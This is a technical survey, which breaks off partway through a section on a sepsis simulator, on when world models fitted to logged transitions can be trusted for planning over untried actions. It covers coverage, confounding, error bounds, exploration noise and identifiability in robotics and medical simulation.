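# Validity of learned world models for planning in unvisited states

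## What logged transitions say about actions nobody took

A world model predicts what will follow an action, given the current state or a history of observations. Engineers fit the model to records of past behaviour, then use a planning program to try out many courses of action in it before a robot moves or a doctor changes a dose. Planning is useful mostly because it considers actions that nobody took, but the records contain no outcomes for those actions to check the predictions against. Whether such a prediction is trustworthy therefore depends partly on the data and partly on assumptions about the world that the data may be unable to confirm.

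### States, actions and plans

*A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) gives the standard definitions for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with acting for reward. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the position of the pieces on a board. An action is what the agent does there. A transition consists of a state, an action, and the state that followed. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, and a reward is a number that the agent collects. A policy is a rule that chooses actions given what the agent observes, and its value is the total reward it collects on average. For tasks with no fixed end, a reward t steps ahead counts g^t as much as one now, where the discount g is a little below 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can have a value above 1/(1 − g), which is 100 when g = 0.99.

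The behaviour policy is the policy, followed by a person or a program, that produced a log. The target policy is the policy or plan whose results one wants to predict. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, wants a world model to support two tasks: planning, or producing a good policy, and off-policy evaluation, or using data from one policy to estimate how well a different target policy would do. A common kind of planner samples many action sequences, rolls each one forward in the model, keeps those that end nearest the goal and samples again around them. Each round compares several actions from the same state, but, as Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two Actions from One State*, each logged transition shows only one action.

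A planner can go beyond the logged data in three ways. It can try a new action in a familiar state, such as turning right at a junction where a warehouse robot has always turned left. It can combine familiar conditions in a new way, such as carrying a heavy box across a wet floor when the robot has only encountered the two separately. Or it can reach a state with features absent from the data, such as a staircase when every logged floor was flat.

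Staircases are the easiest of these to flag automatically. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (Jing and Boularias, 2025) trains a network to compress and rebuild the states in the log, then penalizes plans whose predicted states the network rebuilds badly. In a simulated rope-pushing task, the distance between the rope's final shape and its goal shape fell from 1.39 to 1.01, averaged over five scenes. But the detector scores only the predicted state, so it can miss a wrong prediction. If the model wrongly predicts that an untried right turn leads to a familiar loading bay, the network rebuilds the loading bay well and the penalty stays low.

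### One junction, two worlds

Suppose the robot reaches the same junction 1,000 times, turns left every time, and gets to the loading bay on 600 of those visits. This log could have come from either of two worlds that differ only in what follows a right turn. Turning right would succeed 90% of the time in the short-cut world and 10% of the time in the locked-door world. Because the robot never turned right, both worlds would produce this log with the same probability.

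If we tested a perfect model of each world on 200 visits kept out of training, the two models would have the same held-out prediction error, meaning the error on unused data from the same log. This is true on any measure, because the robot turned left on all 200 of those visits too. The errors would still match after a million more visits if the robot kept turning left. But the best plan is to turn right in the short-cut world and left in the locked-door world.

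Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove a general form of this in *World Models Dream of Success*. If the logged action is always the same function of the situation, then any predictor that uses both the situation and the action has a counterpart that ignores the action it receives and uses the action given by that function instead. The two give the same output on every logged example, so they fit the data equally well. Training can therefore produce a model that does not respond to its action input at all. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes how this happens when the behaviour policy varies its actions very little. The network can then fit the log by learning what usually comes next, averaged over the actions that policy tends to take.

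Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows only that a network can fit the data while ignoring actions, not that trained networks do so. A network shares its parameters across situations, so it may carry over something about right turns from other junctions. How much it carries over has to be measured, and their robot results are not encouraging. They adapted a released video model to a physical arm's surroundings using only successful demonstrations, then gave it action sequences that had failed when the arm executed them. For 65 of 71 failures, the predicted outcome was closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure. This measure is harsher than human judgment. In a separate set of 15 failures, it counted 13 predictions as closer to success, while a majority of human raters saw success in 8, which is still more than half.

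With continuous actions, the problem can be more or less severe. Wu and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which the outcome is the sum of a term that depends on the state and a term proportional to the action. The behaviour policy chooses the action based on the state, then adds noise. The log's information about the action's effect in any direction is then proportional to the number of samples times the variance of the noise in that direction, so without noise even a very long log contains no information about the effect.

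The experiments compare the effects of different actions from the same state by restoring a simulator to a logged state and executing a second action. In a simulated world whose hidden zones respond differently to the same command, 60% more ordinary data raised the success rate of trips between zones from 35% to 38%. Adding 1,024 restored-state pairs instead, about 0.5% extra interaction, raised it to 48%. However, planning success is only a rough measure of how well a model predicts the effect of changing an action. On a two-room navigation task, the same baseline model predicted this effect no better than a constant guess but still reached the goal in 86% of episodes. Changing its training objective, without adding new actions to the data, raised the success rate to 100%.

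Xu and colleagues compared two sources of extra training data in a simulator: 140 fresh failures of a robot policy, and 140 failures made by altering successful demonstrations partway through. The model's values for successful actions were only 0.014 higher than for failing ones after training on the fresh failures, but 0.124 higher after training on the altered demonstrations. The test cases were also altered demonstrations, which favours the second source, and the two sets of failures differed in type and timing. The result is therefore consistent with the argument about same-state comparisons, but doesn't show that those comparisons caused the larger gap.

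### What fifty tries buy

If the robot turns right at random on 5% of its visits, a log of 1,000 visits will contain about 50 right turns. If turning right succeeds with probability p, the observed success rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/50), which peaks at about 0.07 when p = 0.5. That is small enough to tell a 90% success rate from a 10% one, but too large to reliably tell a 65% success rate for right from left's 60%. Halving the error takes four times as many tries.

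The data identify a quantity if knowing their distribution exactly, together with the stated assumptions, would be enough to determine its value. Estimation concerns how close an estimate from a finite sample comes to that value. A log that contains only left turns does not identify the success rate of turning right, no matter how many turns it records. A log of randomly chosen turns does identify it, leaving only sampling error.

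Assumptions can also help identify the effects of actions nobody took. If an engineer knows from a floor plan that the right-hand route mirrors the left-hand one, 1,000 left turns are evidence about both. The conclusion about right turns then depends on the floor plan, and a log of left turns would not reveal a mistake in it.

The support of the log is the set of state-action pairs that the behaviour policy produces with positive probability. Turning right at the junction is outside the support of the all-left log but inside the support of the log with random turns. Coverage is how often the log contains the pairs that a target policy would visit. The usual measure divides the target policy's visit frequency by the log's, so a large ratio means thin coverage. A policy that always turns right at the junction has a ratio of 1/0.05, or 20, there. Che distinguishes all-policy coverage, which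 requires one constant to cap this ratio for every possible policy, from single-policy coverage, which requires a cap for only one policy. All-policy coverage is rarely practical. In Go, nearly every position is reachable under some policy, and a log spread evenly over all positions has a ratio that grows with the number of positions.

The number of logged runs that contain a plan's full sequence of actions falls quickly as the sequence gets longer. If a plan needs right turns at three successive junctions, and the robot randomly turns right 5% of the time at each, a run contains all three turns with probability 0.05³, or 0.000125. On average, 1,000 runs would contain 0.125 examples of the plan, and 8,000 runs would contain one.

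How much this matters depends on the building's layout. If the robot passes all three junctions on every run, whichever way it turns, the log holds about 50 right turns at each. A world model can then join three reasonably well-estimated steps into a sequence that nobody recorded, and the coverage ratio stays at 20 throughout. If only a right turn leads to the next junction, the expected number of right turns falls from 50 at the first junction to 2.5 at the second and 0.125 at the third, where the coverage ratio is 8,000, even when every right turn gets the robot to the next junction.

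Jiang's term for the requirement in the friendlier building is state-action coverage, as opposed to trajectory coverage, which concerns whole sequences. A model that fits one-step transition probabilities needs only state-action coverage. Methods that reweight entire logged runs with importance weights need trajectory coverage, and their ratio here is 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 in either building. State-action coverage is enough only if the recorded state contains everything that affects the next step. If each right turn drains the battery and the log omits battery charge, a model can be accurate for each of three right turns separately and still fail to predict that the robot will be stranded at the third junction.

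### Predicting, intervening and looking back

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) separates three types of question that a prediction might answer. A passive question is about what will happen next if the behaviour policy continues. An interventional question is about what would follow if an action were set from outside, regardless of what the logged agent would have done. Planners need answers to this second type. A hindsight question is about how one past run would have gone with a different action. For example, if a robot turned left on Tuesday and got stuck, what would have happened on that run had it turned right?

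Even when a log contains many right turns, their success rate can be a poor estimate of how often right turns would succeed if a planner chose them. Suppose a human operator can see whether the right-hand corridor is clear and turns right only when it is, but the log does not record the corridor's state. The corridor is clear half the time, and a right turn succeeds 90% of the time when it is clear and 10% when it is blocked. Right turns in the log therefore succeed 90% of the time, although a planner that always turned right would succeed only 50% of the time.

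The corridor is a case of confounding, where an unrecorded factor influences both the logged action and its outcome. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) writes do(A = a) for an action set from outside, and warns that a predictor fitted to observed actions is not automatically a model of do(A = a). According to *Counterfactual World Models*, it is one if there is no hidden confounding and the log covers every relevant action in every relevant situation, a condition called overlap. Fifty turns chosen by coin flip satisfy both conditions at this junction, since the coin does not depend on the corridor.

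Even a perfect randomised experiment is not enough to answer hindsight questions, which ask what a different action would have done on the same run. Suppose the luck of each run is a number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a left turn scores U. A right turn might also score U, or it might score 1 − U. Under either rule, each action's scores are uniform between 0 and 1, so no amount of data on one action per run can distinguish the rules. Yet if a left turn scored 0.9, a right turn on that run would have scored 0.9 under the first rule and 0.1 under the second. *WhatIf* (2026) proves the same point for robot manipulation, with Gaussian noise in place of U.

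With an extra assumption, one can work out from logged transitions what would have happened had the agent acted differently. If noise adds the same amount to the outcome whichever action the agent takes, one can add the gap between the observed and predicted outcomes to the prediction for the alternative action. *Counterfactual World Models* does this on four simulated physical systems and raises the share of variance explained in the true alternative outcomes from 38–46% to 86–96%. The simulators supplied those true outcomes, which an ordinary log lacks, so such a log could not have confirmed the assumption. Robotics papers often call any untried action "counterfactual", which obscures that choosing the next action requires only an interventional prediction, meaning a prediction of what will happen if the agent takes it.

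Logged transitions are similarly limited in explaining why a plan failed. The fault may lie with the planning procedure or with the model it relied on. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) constructs two-step worlds that produce identical records, however many episodes are collected, but differ in how much of the failure is due to each. The ambiguity comes entirely from actions the agent never tried, so it can remain even when the model is exact on everything the agent visited.

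### From one-step errors to the value of a plan

A plan's value is a sum over many steps, so small errors can accumulate. The simulation lemma is the standard tool for bounding the total error. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces it to work by Kearns and Singh in 2002. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives a complete proof that is short enough to follow here.

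P denotes the real transition probabilities and Q the model's. For a fixed target policy, V(s) is the real value from state s, and W(s) is the value the model predicts. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's rewards are correct. The one-step error is the total-variation distance between P and Q, which is the share of probability the model puts on the wrong next states. If a model of the short-cut world is used in the locked-door world, its one-step error for turning right at the junction is 0.8.

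1. Each value equals the immediate reward plus g times the expected value of the next state s′. Subtract one equation from the other and the rewards cancel. Averaged over the policy's choice of action, V(s) − W(s) = g·E_P[V(s′)] − g·E_Q[W(s′)].

2. Add and subtract g·E_P[W(s′)]. The right-hand side becomes g·E_P[V(s′) − W(s′)] plus g·(E_P[W(s′)] − E_Q[W(s′)]). The piece with V in it is the same gap one step later. The other piece is the damage from a single wrong prediction.

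3. Apply the same equation to the later gap, and keep going. The whole gap turns into a sum of single-step damages along the path that the policy takes in the real world, with weights g, g², g³ and so on.

4. W lies between 0 and 1/(1 − g). Misplacing a share of probability therefore shifts its expected value by at most that share times 1/(1 − g).

5. The weights sum to g/(1 − g). If e is the average one-step error along the path, using the same weights, then |V − W| ≤ g·e/(1 − g)².

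With g = 0.99 and e = 0.001, the bound is 9.9 on a scale that runs to 100. If a model assigns 0.1% of the probability to the wrong outcomes at each step, its estimate of a plan's value may be off by up to about a tenth of the whole range.

A value error about this large can actually occur. Lobel and Parr derive the exact worst case when the error limit holds in every state, and for these numbers it is 9.0. In their example, the true environment stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, while the model has a small probability at each step of moving to a state that gives no reward. The usual formula does become loose for larger model errors. At e = 0.02 it gives 198, which is more than the largest possible value error, while the exact worst case is 66.

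An error bound describes the worst case, which may not occur. Zhu and colleagues show that a model can have the largest possible total variation error and still value every policy correctly, if its mistakes involve only things that don't affect reward. They also show that an arbitrarily small error can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied actions. One plan is guaranteed to beat another only if its predicted advantage exceeds the sum of their error bounds. If each bound is 9.9, the predicted advantage must be more than 19.8.

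The e in the lemma is the model's average error over the states and actions that the target policy visits, which the log may not contain. Held-out error is an average over the behaviour policy's visits. The two are linked by coverage. If no state-action pair is more than C times as frequent under the target policy as in the log, then e is at most C times the average error on the log. When C is 20, a logged error of 0.001 means e could be as high as 0.02, which raises the lemma's bound to 198, too large to rule anything out. If the target policy takes an action that never appears in the log, no finite C exists. In the all-left log, both models have zero error, but the wrong one misplaces 80% of the probability at the turn that decides the plan.

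Other versions of the lemma change where this difficulty appears. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents one that uses the model's error on logged data and adds a second term for how far the target policy departs from the behaviour policy. The version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages the error over the state-action pairs that the target policy visits inside the learned model. An engineer can list those pairs beforehand by running the model, but measuring the error there still takes real transitions from the same pairs.

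Jiang also raises a problem with the error measure. Many deep-learning world models output a single predicted observation and minimise its squared distance from the real one. A small squared distance does not imply a small total-variation error, because a model whose predicted image is off by one pixel puts all its probability on the wrong image. Such a model can still be good enough if predicted value changes smoothly with the state, so that a slightly wrong state has nearly the right value. Linear control problems have this property, but it is much less obvious that problems with abrupt differences between states do, such as when a door is either locked or open.

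### Why planners find the errors

The lemma takes the target policy as given, but a planner chooses its policy after consulting the model. The planner therefore tends to choose plans whose value the model overestimates. This tendency is called model exploitation.

A planner that picks the plan with the highest predicted value will tend to overestimate that plan, even if the model's errors average zero across all plans. Suppose 100 untried plans are each worth exactly 50, and the model's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The highest predicted value will be about 75. The planner picks that plan and gets 50, about 25 less than predicted. Accordingly, Wu and colleagues' bound on planning losses includes the largest prediction error among all the candidate plans, whereas training minimises an average over logged transitions.

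Dann and colleagues note that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly, a problem they call simulator exploitation. To address it, they search for policies on which the model and reality disagree most, and collect new real transitions there. In continuous-control experiments, this cut prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. Someone with only a fixed log cannot collect those transitions and must instead use pessimism, which lowers the predicted value of plans that the data cover poorly.

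## Latent world models trained with more or less exploration noise

A warehouse robot that steers by camera receives images rather than its numerical position, so a world model trained on its log has to learn both what the state is and how actions change it. In *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) study when a log determines both. Their setting is simple enough to allow a full proof, and they can increase the randomness in the logged actions while holding almost everything else constant.

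### Recovering the state and the effect of actions

The hidden state z is a short list of numbers. One step changes it to

z′ = Az + Ba + noise,

where a is the action, the matrix A carries the old state forward, the matrix B gives the effect of the action, and the noise is Gaussian and independent of both. At every step the state has a standard Gaussian distribution, with variance 1 in every direction and no correlation between coordinates. The model never sees z. It sees an observation x, which is an unknown and possibly very nonlinear function of z. The one restriction is that different states always look different.

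The model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a compact representation of the next observation instead of its pixels. An encoder h maps each observation x to a representation h(x), and a predictor F uses h(x) and the action to predict h(x′), the representation of the next observation. Training minimises the average squared distance between the prediction and h(x′). The encoder could make this distance zero by giving every observation the same representation, so the theory also requires the representations to have a standard Gaussian distribution.

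A standard Gaussian looks the same after any rotation, so training cannot recover the original axes. The best possible result is h(x) = Rz, where R is a rotation or reflection, with a predictor that outputs R(Az + Ba), the average next state in the new coordinates. This is enough for a planner that measures distance to a goal, because R preserves distances. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that if rotation does not affect the costs and the predicted transitions are correct, the best plan in the representation is also the best plan in the real environment.

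Zhang and colleagues' theorem requires two margins to be positive. The spectral margin depends on Az + Ba, the predictable part of the next state. The variance of Az + Ba in any direction is the share of the next state's variance that a perfect predictor could explain. If λ_min is the smallest such share and λ_max the largest, the spectral margin is λ_min − λ_max². The action margin is how much the action still varies once we know the state, measured in the direction where that variance is smallest. When both conditions hold, any model that reaches the lowest possible loss has recovered the state up to R, and it predicts the average next state correctly for every state and every action.

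In the proof, the representation has a constant total variance, so lowering the loss means making the representation more predictable. Hermite polynomials split the encoder's output into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-order parts, much as sine waves decompose a periodic signal, but for functions of Gaussian variables. The linear part has a predictable share of at least λ_min, and the nonlinear parts have at most λ_max². Suppose the predictable shares of two state coordinates are 0.6 and 0.5. A quadratic function of the first coordinate has a share of 0.6² = 0.36, which is less than 0.5, so the encoder gets a lower loss by representing the second coordinate than by representing the quadratic function. If the second coordinate's share were 0.2, the quadratic function would be more predictable and the argument would fail.

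When the linear solution is optimal, the Gaussian requirement forces it to be a rotation or reflection R. The predictor must then equal R(Az + Ba) wherever the logged data has positive density, which is everywhere if the action margin is positive.

Zhang and colleagues tested the spectral condition by raising the smaller share from 0.1 to 0.6 with the larger one fixed at 0.6. Errors in the recovered state and transitions fell smoothly, with no jump at the condition's threshold of 0.36, so the condition is sufficient but not a sharp boundary.

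The Gaussian assumption is harder to drop. Klindt and colleagues, who proved the earlier version of the theorem without actions, also show that among worlds with independent state variables and additive noise, only Gaussian ones guarantee linear recovery. They then trained encoders on images of a simulated two-joint arm. A linear function of the true joint angles explained up to 95% of the variance in the representation when pairs of frames came from a Gaussian random walk over those angles, but never more than about 50% when the pairs came from a trained policy's episodes. The policy's data broke several assumptions at once, so the drop cannot be attributed to any one of them. Still, a log of competent, goal-directed behaviour may be a poor source for learning the state itself, apart from the question of untried actions.

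### No noise and a little noise

A one-dimensional example shows how a model can mispredict when the action margin is zero. Let A = 0.5 and B = 0.4, and suppose the behaviour policy always sets a = z. The mean next state is then 0.9z. A model with A = 0.9 and B = 0 makes the same prediction on every logged transition. But if a planner considers the action a = −z, the true mean is 0.1z, while this model still predicts 0.9z.

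In general, if the logged action is always Kz for some matrix K, the log determines only the combination A + BK. The same limit appears in *Finite Time Identification in Unstable Linear Systems* (2017), where the learner observes the state directly, so images and neural networks are not the cause. The paper's remedy is to run several randomly drawn feedback rules. In our example, a second rule that sets a = −z would give an average next state of 0.1z. Solving A + B = 0.9 and A − B = 0.1 then gives A = 0.5 and B = 0.4.

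Zhang and colleagues add noise to a single rule instead. Their behaviour policy chooses

a = √(1 − s²)·Kz + s·(fresh standard Gaussian noise),

which makes the action margin s². Any s above zero therefore satisfies the theorem's second condition. But a log with s = 0.001 is hardly more useful than one with s = 0, and a second result measures the difference.

Let d be a predictor's excess error on the logged actions, meaning its error beyond what the world's own noise makes unavoidable. Suppose a broader set of actions has the same mean as the logged ones in each state, but variance 1 instead of s². For every d above zero, some predictor has an excess error of d on the logged actions and d/s² on the broader ones. With s = 0.1 and d = 0.01, the excess error on the broader actions is 1.0, which is as large as the variance of one state coordinate.

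We can build such a predictor by adding to the correct one a term proportional to how far the action departs from its usual value in that state. Here the constant of proportionality is 1, so the term raises the mean squared error by 0.01 on the log, where departures have variance 0.01, and by 1.0 on broader actions, where the variance is 1.

Predictors like this can be quite ordinary. In the one-number example with s = 0.1, one such model ignores the action and always predicts 0.898z. Its excess error on the logged data is 0.4² × 0.01 = 0.0016, which raises the held-out loss by less than 1% because unavoidable noise already contributes about 0.192. On the broader actions, its excess error is 0.16, a hundred times larger.

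The figure of 1.0 is an attainable worst case, and a particular trained model may do much better. Training might never produce the bad predictor, and enough data would reveal its error. If an engineer fits the one-number system by linear regression with s = 0.1, the standard error on B is about 0.44 after 100 transitions, which is larger than B itself, but only about 0.014 after 100,000. A flexible network can also do worse than 1/s² suggests, because that ratio is an upper bound only for predictors whose errors are linear in the state and action.

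### The noise sweep and the planning test

The experiments used two-dimensional states and actions, four nonlinear observation functions, and 100,000 transitions per run. Zhang and colleagues raised s from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, with five runs at each level for each observation function. Their behaviour policy keeps the overall spread of actions the same at every level. A histogram of the logged actions would look identical at s = 0 and s = 1, so an engineer who checked only for a wide range of actions would miss the problem.

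The test used the same random actions for every model, with twice the standard deviation of the logged actions. With no exploration noise (s = 0), the models predicted the behaviour policy's own actions accurately but made large errors on the test actions and failed to separate the contributions of A and B. Both problems lessened as s rose. The error in the recovered state stayed low at every noise level, which suggests that the problems came from how the models learned the effects of actions. Keeping the state distribution constant required slightly more noise in the world at high s, but that should have made prediction harder. Because the test actions were the same at every noise level, the sweep checks the direction of the theory's prediction but not the exact factor of 1/s².

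For the planning test, each model rolled out 210 candidate plans, each repeating one action for six steps. The planner chose the plan whose predicted endpoint was closest to the encoded goal, and the researchers then ran that plan in the true dynamics without noise. Each of the 180 goals was the true endpoint of some candidate, so a planner with a perfect model would have reached every goal exactly. For all four observation functions, the average distance from the goal fell sharply as s increased and was almost zero at the higher noise levels.

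No candidate action was longer than 1.4, an ordinary length in the log. The low-noise models failed because the plans paired ordinary actions with states in which the behaviour policy would have done something else. This is good evidence that variation in actions, given the state, can determine whether a plan works. It is weaker evidence about stronger planners, because a fixed menu of 210 plans leaves little room to exploit errors in the model. The goals were also drawn from the endpoints of those plans, so the experiment did not test the separate difficulty of new goals that lead into unfamiliar scenes.

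### What full support is worth

The theorem covers every state and every action, but strictly speaking it involves no unvisited state-action pairs, so it is not a guarantee about unvisited situations. Gaussian noise has positive density everywhere, so when s is above zero, the support of the log includes every pair. With unlimited data, the behaviour policy would eventually try something close to any action in something close to any state.

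A finite log may contain no large departures from the usual action. With s = 0.1 and a one-dimensional action, a departure of more than 1 is more than ten standard deviations and has a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻²³, so a log of 100,000 transitions will not contain one. A predictor that is right for smaller departures and wrong by 1 beyond that point would have an excess logged error of about 10⁻²³, but its error on the broader actions would be 0.32, since about a third of those actions depart by more than 1. Unlimited data would determine the right answer in this region, but with a finite log, any practical confidence in a network's prediction there comes from its tendency to continue smoothly from where it has data.

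Real motors also have limits. If the noise never moved the action by more than half a unit, the support would be a band around the usual actions, and the theorem's last step would fail. An engineer could still predict beyond the band by assuming a form for the dynamics. In *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control*, Van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2023) give the condition for identifying a noise-free linear system with n state variables and m inputs from its log. If the log contains n + m linearly independent samples of state and input together, exactly one pair of matrices A and B fits, and it predicts the response to any input from any state.

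An example system has one state variable x and one input u, which opens a valve. From x = 1 with u = 0, the next state is 0.5. From x = 0 with u = 1, it is 2. The only linear model Ax + Bu that fits both samples has A = 0.5 and B = 2, and it predicts that u = 10 from x = 0 will give 20. But if the valve is fully open at u = 1, the next state will still be 2. More samples with u between 0 and 1 could rule out the linear model if the response is curved there, but they could not confirm its prediction at u = 10, because a valve that stops opening at u = 1 would give the same data.

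Logged data can support predictions about all actions in two ways. One is to add Gaussian noise to the actions, which tests the response everywhere given enough data. The other is to assume the response has a linear form, so that a few samples from a small region determine it everywhere, although those samples can't show whether the assumption holds outside that region.

### Persistent excitation

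Persistent excitation is a standard condition in control engineering for inputs that are varied enough to identify a linear system. To check it for a single input sequence, engineers write k copies of the sequence as rows, each shifted one step from the row above, and keep only the columns that are full. The sequence is persistently exciting of order k if no row is a linear combination of the others. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0 is persistently exciting of order 2 because its rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0), while the sequence 1, 1, 1 is not because both of its rows are (1, 1).

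Willems' fundamental lemma, which van Waarde and colleagues explain, guarantees that an input that is persistently exciting of order n + 1 produces the n + m independent samples if the system is controllable, meaning that the inputs can steer every part of the state. An input that is not persistently exciting may produce too few. If a heater runs at constant power in a room that has already reached its steady temperature, every sample is the same, and logging more of them cannot separate the heater's effect from the room's own heat loss. *A new perspective on Willems' fundamental lemma* (2025) gives examples of inputs that lack persistent excitation and constructs controllable systems for which they produce too few independent samples.

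Some control tasks can be solved without fully identifying the system. Van Waarde and colleagues describe an unstable linear system with two state variables and one input. Identifying it takes three independent samples, but their log has only two, so infinitely many pairs of matrices A and B fit the data. One feedback rule still stabilises all of them. In each of the two logged states, the rule chooses the input recorded there. Every other state is a combination of those two, and because the system is linear, its response under the rule is the same combination of the recorded responses, whichever A and B are correct.

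Sadeghi Hafshejani and Shirani Faradonbeh (2026), in *On Stochastic Continuous-Time Linear System Identification for Adaptive Stabilization*, found something similar in a simulated chemical reactor with noise. When they weakened the input's influence on a pattern of motion that dies out by itself, their estimates of A and B became much worse, but controllers built from those estimates stabilised the reactor about as often as before. They also found diminishing returns to stronger random inputs. The failure probability fell only as a power of the input variance, because the state follows a larger input more closely, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

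A small action margin is therefore a warning sign, but how serious it is depends on the plan. It matters little if the plan never uses the weakly explored direction, or if errors in that direction fade before they affect the outcome. It is serious when a planner compares plans that differ mainly in that direction, as in Zhang and colleagues' planning test.

### Choosing which transitions to collect

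Random noise spreads exploration over all actions, including many whose results the learner could already predict. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, compared random actions with deliberately chosen ones in a small simulated software project whose state includes a backlog, technical debt and a count of bugs. In one rule, the number of new bugs is the debt divided by a constant k, rounded down. If the debt never reaches 4, k values of 4, 5 and 6 all predict zero new bugs, so the learner cannot tell from the log which is correct.

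The learner started with 108 candidate rules, including the true one, and discarded any that made a wrong prediction. An active policy chose the action on which the remaining candidates disagreed most. It broke ties in favor of shipping features, which builds up debt. Across five hidden rules, the active policy needed an average of 11.2 transitions to find the right one, compared with 14.7 for random actions. These averages understate the difference, because random actions never identified two of the five rules within the budget. They rarely built up enough debt for the effect of a large k to show.

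A bigger model did not make up for uninformative data. The researchers gave random-action transitions from this world to three language models, with between 7 and 30 billion parameters, and asked each to write a program for the rules. On test cases covering the different branches of the rules, the largest model's program was right 33% of the time, and the other two were each right 43% of the time. Using 1,000 random transitions instead of 100 did not help either, because the larger set contained essentially the same distinct examples.

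The experiment tested only five rules in one deterministic world, and elimination worked so cleanly only because the true rule was among them. If it had been missing, the last remaining rule could still have been wrong about untried transitions. The experiment does show that a planner can also be used to find and reach states where the candidate models make different predictions.

### Hindsight needs one more assumption

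The example in which right turns score either U or 1 − U showed that even random exploration does not settle hindsight questions. *Counterfactual World Models* (November 2026) proves a more general result that covers generative models.

A generative model produces an outcome by feeding a random number into a function that depends on the state and action. To estimate what would have happened under a different action, one can infer the random number behind an observed outcome and feed it in again with the new action. Even a perfect fit to unlimited data does not determine the result, because the random numbers can be relabeled separately for each action without changing any predicted distribution. For example, if the noise e is a standard Gaussian, a model that uses e for every action can be changed to use −e for right turns. It still fits every logged transition equally well, but gives different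 answers about what would have happened.

The extra assumption that repairs this is that actions and disturbances act as separate forces. Take a boat that starts at position 0 and moves with velocity a + e(1 + kx), where a is the speed from the engine, e is the unknown strength of the current, and k describes how the current changes with position x. After a short time t, the boat has moved approximately

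t(a + e) + ½t²·k·e(a + e).

The engine and the current add in the first term and multiply each other only in the second. The second term contains t², so it is small over a short step, and changing the engine speed shifts the boat by nearly the same distance whatever the current is. If the model predicted 10 metres for the speed used and 12 for an alternative, and the boat went 7, the hindsight estimate for the alternative is 7 + (12 − 10) = 9 metres.

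Under this assumption and some smoothness conditions, the squared error of the estimate, relative to the variance the disturbance causes, shrinks with the square of the step length. The assumption fails for a worn motor that delivers an unknown fraction of its command, because the disturbance multiplies the action from the start. It can also fail when a robot may or may not touch an object during the step.

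Ordinary logs can sometimes reveal such a failure but cannot rule it out. If outcomes are more spread out under one action than another, the action and the disturbance must interact. But when a right turn scores 1 − U, the spreads are equal even though the two interact, and the hindsight rule's squared error is four times that of ignoring the observed outcome and predicting the average.

In simulated tests, the corrected model found an action that would have reached the goal in 35–69% of past events. A planner with the true simulator but no knowledge of the outcome did so in 14–23%. This comparison shows how much an observed outcome reveals about the disturbance behind it. It does not make the corrected model a better guide to the next decision, because a planner cannot observe the outcome before choosing an action.

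None of this affects a planner looking ahead, which needs only interventional predictions. An action's expected value is an average over possible disturbances, so it depends on the distribution of that action's outcomes, not on how they pair with the outcomes of other actions. Left and right turns both average 0.5 whether a right turn scores U or 1 − U. If a current persists from one step to the next, past drift helps predict future drift, but the model can account for this by taking past observations as input, and the prediction is still interventional.

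The two conditions for learning these averages from a log are overlap and the absence of hidden confounding. Zhang and colleagues' noisy policy meets both by design, because it acts on a state that the image fully reveals and its noise is independent of everything else.

Even a learner that uses hindsight may not need the true hindsight answer. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train a policy by comparing the return it received with the predicted returns of alternative actions under the same luck. They note that several causal models can fit the same decision process while giving different hindsight answers, and that the estimated direction of improvement is correct on average with any of them. The choice of model can affect only how much that estimate varies between batches of experience.

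## A hospital simulator tested against intensive-care records

Hospital records can fail both conditions for learning an action's effect from a log. Doctors do not choose doses at random, so some treatments may be very rare for some kinds of patient. Doctors also often act on things they notice at the bedside but never write down, so hidden factors may influence who gets which treatment. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2023) examines what can still be learned about a simulator from such records. It tests the Pulse Physiology Engine, a program that simulates the human body, against the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs.

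Pulse is engineered rather than learned from data. Kitware, the software company that develops it, describes it in *About Pulse* as a set of body systems modelled much like electrical circuits, with feedback between them and a time step of 20 milliseconds. The developers took many of the component models from published research and, according to Kitware's *System Methodology*, tuned the combined model around a stable resting state. They represent illness as a disturbance to that state. Earlier checks compared Pulse's outputs with values from the medical literature and with expert opinion.

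Cornish and colleagues treat a simulator as a function that takes a patient's starting condition, a sequence of treatments and some random numbers, and returns simulated measurements. Their argument doesn't depend on where the simulator came from, so it also applies to a neural network trained on logged transitions. Knowledge of physiology may still justify some trust in predictions about treatments that nobody has tried.

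### What a correct simulator would predict

Cornish and colleagues call a simulator interventionally correct if its outputs have the same probability distribution that real outcomes would have when someone imposes the actions from outside. This must hold for every sequence of actions and essentially every starting condition. If 30% of patients with a certain starting condition would die under a certain course of treatment, 30% of the patients simulated with that condition and treatment must die too, but the simulator need not predict which real patients will die.

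A planner with such a simulator could work out the results of any policy, including one that chooses each dose after seeing the latest readings. Under this definition, one wrong average for one sequence makes a simulator incorrect, even if the error would never change a decision.

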